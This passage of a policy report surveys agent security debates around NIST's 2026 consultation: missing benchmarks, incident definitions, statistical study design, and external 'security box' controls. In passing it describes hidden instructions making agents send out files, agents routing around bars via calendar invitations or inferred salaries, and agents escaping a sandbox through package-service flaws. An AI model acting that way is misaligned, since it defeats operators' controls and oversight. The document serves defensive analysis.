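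Governments could also place the requirements on the platforms that supply agents. Since most of the organisations VentureBeat surveyed rely on their platform's controls, safer defaults would protect many small customers. Small companies that sell competing platforms would still have to pay to meet the requirements.

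## Why is the field still called experimental?

Trade associations that oppose binding rules often argue that the field is too young for such rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, TechNet told NIST that agentic AI is still in its infancy and that guidance should leave "meaningful room for experimentation". Developers and researchers use similar words, but they don't all mean the same thing.

### Who uses such words, and what they mean

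The Frontier Model Forum regards existing defences as useful but unfinished. In its June brief, it calls current practices "an early but evolving foundation" and expects them to need continual reassessment as agents become more capable. In its reply to NIST three months earlier, the Forum (2026) had called the field "still nascent" and prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness".

In its own reply, Anthropic describes "a period of active experimentation" in how companies build agents. Browsing agents, coding agents and teams of agents differ so much that they need different controls, and Anthropic considers some of this variety healthy. Its complaint is that although agent security is improving, there is no agreed way to measure by how much.

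Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Help Net Security that the field is "too nascent" for controlled comparisons of incident rates in real use.

A defence can be experimental in one of these senses and mature in another. Virtual machines, for example, are well understood, but nobody has measured how many agent incidents they prevent.

Some of those who call the field experimental also benefit from that description, so each of their reasons should be checked separately. TechNet's members would have to comply with any mandate, and Anthropic argues in the same letter that prescriptive rules could lock in the wrong designs.

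### No common measure of security

According to Anthropic, the field has security technology but lacks tools to assess how secure a particular system is. Most benchmarks test a model in isolation, against artificial attacks, in settings unlike those where companies use agents. Realistic tests must be custom-built each time, so organisations rarely run them, and the results are hard to compare.

The published results support this complaint, since models do far worse in security vendors' tests than in Gray Swan's. A bank that wants an agent to read customers' email can't tell which results better reflect its own risk.

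The gap has narrowed for models since March, because Gray Swan now publishes comparable scores for many of them, but it remains wide for complete agents. Anthropic expects this difference to last, since a model's resistance to attack is fairly easy to test in a standard way, while a product's controls depend on who uses it and for what. The Frontier Model Forum says the field also needs standard tests of reliability on sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking.

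Government testers are working on more realistic methods. Slides from NCCoE (2026), NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, describe plans to test agent hijacking in realistic environments with automated attackers. NIST staff also manually attack the agent products of US companies that volunteer.

A study that filled the gap would test whole agents as organisations run them, with their usual tools, permissions and sandboxes. Every agent would face the same skilled attackers for the same number of attempts. The testers would switch off one control at a time and record how much harm the attackers did and how many legitimate tasks the agent finished. If a second laboratory repeated the work and ranked the agents in roughly the same order, buyers would have a usable measure.

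### No studies linking controls to fewer incidents

Koyejo expects specific technical controls to reduce incidents because they did so elsewhere. His example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He says auditable controls like this reduced breaches in a way that general policy commitments could not. The analogy is reasonable but isn't evidence about agents. The benefits he reports from early adopters of technical standards for AI security are faster purchasing and easier audits, not fewer incidents.

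Nancy Wang of 1Password argues that an agent with narrow permissions and temporary credentials "simply cannot access" anything outside those permissions. Nobody needs a trial to establish that if the software enforces the permissions correctly, but a trial would show how often organisations grant the right permissions and how much harm comes from access that an agent legitimately needs.

Such a study would have to be larger than the existing surveys. Suppose that 18% of organisations have a confirmed incident during the study, which was the share in VentureBeat's June survey, and that a control halves this to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of organisations needed in each group is about:

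(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ (0.18 − 0.09)² ≈ 222

That makes about 450 organisations, or four times VentureBeat's sample. If the control prevented only a quarter of incidents, the study would need about 1,000 organisations in each group.

Organisations that adopt a control early probably differ from the rest in other ways, so even a large study comparing the two groups wouldn't reliably show whether the control works. A platform with thousands of business customers could solve this by turning on a new default, such as a sandbox, for a randomly chosen half of them a few months before the others. Every customer would eventually get the protection, and the delay would allow a fair comparison.

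Even a good study might go out of date. Anthropic wrote in March that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents, and that it expected this to change. A low incident rate may therefore reflect a lack of serious attackers, in which case a control that looks unnecessary this year could matter a great deal next year.

Anthropic also argues that the field invests too little in studying agents after release. It wants others to publish similar research because no single firm's users are representative. Its studies so far mostly describe how people supervise agents and provide little evidence on whether supervision prevents incidents.

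### What counts as an incident

Nobody can compare incident rates without agreeing on what to count. Anthropic objects that the official US definition doesn't fit an agent using access its user gave it. Microsoft made the same point to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

Anthropic traces the gap to several NIST publications. The one on attacks against machine learning leaves out failures caused by design flaws, the one on misuse leaves out accidental harm, and the one on secure development stops before deployment. A draft on the risks of generative AI mentioned wrongly specified goals, but NIST removed this from the final version. Anthropic considers each choice reasonable on its own, but together they produce the gap.

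*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives a new definition of a "control incident" that covers some of these cases, because it includes breaches of the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies. The agencies don't discuss Anthropic's three examples, so the table gives one reading of how the definitions would apply.

| Event | Ordinary cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
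|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an agent send out private files | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| An agent deletes too much email after an ambiguous request | Probably not | Probably not, because the user asked for a deletion |
| An agent without email access passes on a message through a calendar invitation | Probably not | Possibly, if the operator meant to stop it sending messages |
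| An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from other files | Probably not | Possibly, if the bar was meant to keep salaries private |

The word "implicit" brings in the last two cases, but someone then has to decide what the operator intended, so two careful companies could have identical events and report different totals. The agencies also wrote mainly for developers, although they note that the practices may apply to deployers too. According to National Law Review, they define a near-miss separately, which should at least stop companies from adding near-misses to their incident counts, as some surveys have done.

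Even with consistent definitions, the data would have other problems. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) contains the abstracts from its May workshop on AI incidents. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, warned there that isolated incidents give little insight into how likely they are to recur. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand agent tasks but might not be in a hundred million, and public databases rarely record the number of tasks. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that incident records often rely on second-hand accounts and lack details of the system involved. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to report incidents.

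An inexpensive first step would be to give the same 50 case descriptions to incident teams at different companies and see how often they agree. If they disagreed about most of the cases that had no attacker, a national count would mean little until the definitions improved. McGregor's slides suggest they might disagree, because he separates accidents, security incidents and deliberate misuse, but says misuse is also a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request.

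### Agents that change faster than evaluations

A test result describes an agent as it was on the day of the test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, summarises the company's reply to NIST in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. It notes that after a test, the developer may update the model, the organisation may rewrite its prompts, or someone may connect a new tool. Any of these can introduce a new way to fail, so AWS advises organisations to keep testing after launch.

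There is some evidence that test results go stale. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 had become worse at resisting jailbreaks during its development, and the models in Gray Swan's first large competition were old within a year. But a few examples don't show how quickly this usually happens.

Automation can help with known weaknesses. Wang recommends running a prepared set of attacks after every change to the model, prompts or settings, and having people investigate only the results that differ from last time. Koyejo's laboratory has reduced the computing needed for automated attacks by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods. These tests would catch a defence that had got worse, but would be less likely to find a new kind of attack, since fixed lists of attacks have repeatedly made weak filters look strong.

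A study could follow a dozen agents for a year, testing them after every update with both a fixed set of attacks and people free to invent new ones. It would show how often an update changes an agent's security by more than chance would explain. A buyer would learn very little from an annual certificate if such changes happened every few weeks, but the complaint about speed would be much weaker if they were rare.

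The pace of change matters less for deterministic controls, because a rule that blocks an address blocks it for any model. But a more capable model may still find a gap in the rule that earlier models missed.

### Security and usefulness

The Frontier Model Forum's open questions show why tighter limits are hard to apply. One proposal is adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives each permission only when it needs it and loses it straight afterwards. But people value agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, and someone or something would have to grant the permission again each day. The Forum also asks how user fatigue affects human oversight, and whether people could supervise whole workflows and step in only for sensitive or uncertain actions.

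The evidence on how defences affect an agent's usefulness is patchy. Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, while Claude Code's sandbox made the agent less disruptive by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic explains that an agent can act more freely inside a tight boundary because the boundary provides more of the protection. Stronger security therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful.

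AWS suggests organisations give agents autonomy gradually, one type of action at a time. At first a person decides every high-stakes case, and the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent's recommendations keep matching the person's decisions, the organisation can switch to reviewing actions afterwards and eventually stop routine checks. It can restore them if results get worse.

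This would produce useful data, but agreement between the reviewer and the agent can mislead. A reviewer who approves everything will agree with the agent every time, and AWS itself warns that approval becomes a reflex when there are too many requests. A long run of good recommendations also doesn't show how the agent will behave when it first reads a malicious email. A better study would randomly assign similar tasks to different levels of restriction, include some harmful recommendations, and measure both the time saved and the harm that got through.

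Mature fields also face trade-offs of this kind. Banks have argued for decades about how many honest payments to delay to catch a fraud. But a bank can estimate the losses from delays and from fraud using its own records, while a company choosing limits for an agent usually has to guess.

### The case that existing practice is enough

Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations told NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. The Technology Policy Institute found that this was the most common position in the responses.

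AWS gives the fullest argument for putting security controls outside the model. It describes an agent as ordinary software with a language model in the middle, and says most of what can go wrong has an older equivalent, such as excessive permissions, compromised suppliers and confused deputies. AWS argues that organisations can't rely on the model to enforce security, so everything the agent does should pass through a "security box" of external controls. These limit which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach. If the box blocks access to payroll data, the organisation doesn't need to know how often an attacker could trick the model into requesting it.

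On this view, much of the missing research matters less than it seems, because the parts of the box have long histories outside AI. AWS runs agents in small virtual machines and has mathematically verified key parts of the software that isolates them. The incidents of 2026 also support this view. A security auditor could have recognised many of the failures, such as open internet connections and exposed credentials, without knowing anything about language models.

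Amazon sells a product built from these parts, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its other publications are also less confident. In a paper on multi-agent systems, AWS writes that traditional practices are necessary but "cannot fully address" the challenges, and that how well controls work depends on the model's version. In a separate post, AWS says autonomous agents require "fundamentally different security approaches".

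AWS also claims that manipulating the model cannot bypass the box. This is true if the box is built correctly, but OpenAI's agents escaped theirs by exploiting flaws in the package service. AWS expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, which would make enforcement depend on a model's judgement again.

### Where the two views conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims concern different parts of the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, which says the field is at an early stage, agrees that conventional controls suit the execution environment and access to tools. But it considers the model and the harness unpredictable in ways that traditional security wasn't designed for.

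| Part of the agent | What existing practice supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Isolation and network rules | How often capable agents find gaps in them |
| Tools and credentials | Access control and short-lived credentials | How to turn a request in ordinary language into narrow permissions |
| Harness | Logging and points at which to block an action | How to protect memory and messages between agents |
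| Model | Very little | How to make it resist malicious instructions reliably |

The two sides disagree over whether controls outside the model can be enough. The Forum says that effective security also needs "reasoning-based defenses", which judge what an action means. In the case of the invoice agent, external controls that allowed routine bills would also have allowed the contract renewal. AWS would send high-stakes payments to a person, but that only helps if the software can recognise them.

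They also disagree about how much incident response must change. At the NIST workshop, Robert Saul of AWS argued that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline", only the same planning applied to new assets and failures. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells agent security, rejected both that view and the idea of starting again. He keeps the usual stages but argues that each has a weak point. For example, responders may need to contain an agent by withdrawing its authority, because cutting off part of a network won't stop it acting through outside services. They may also be unable to reproduce what the agent did unless they recorded the conditions of the original run. In its report on the workshop, as quoted by MeriTalk, NIST warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

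According to the think tank CNAS, the new problem is judgement. Organisations have always had to decide whether software would carry out its instructions correctly, but they must also trust an agent to choose the right action. Isolation and access control limit the damage from a bad choice, but organisations can't use them to predict how often an agent will choose badly among the actions it is allowed to take.
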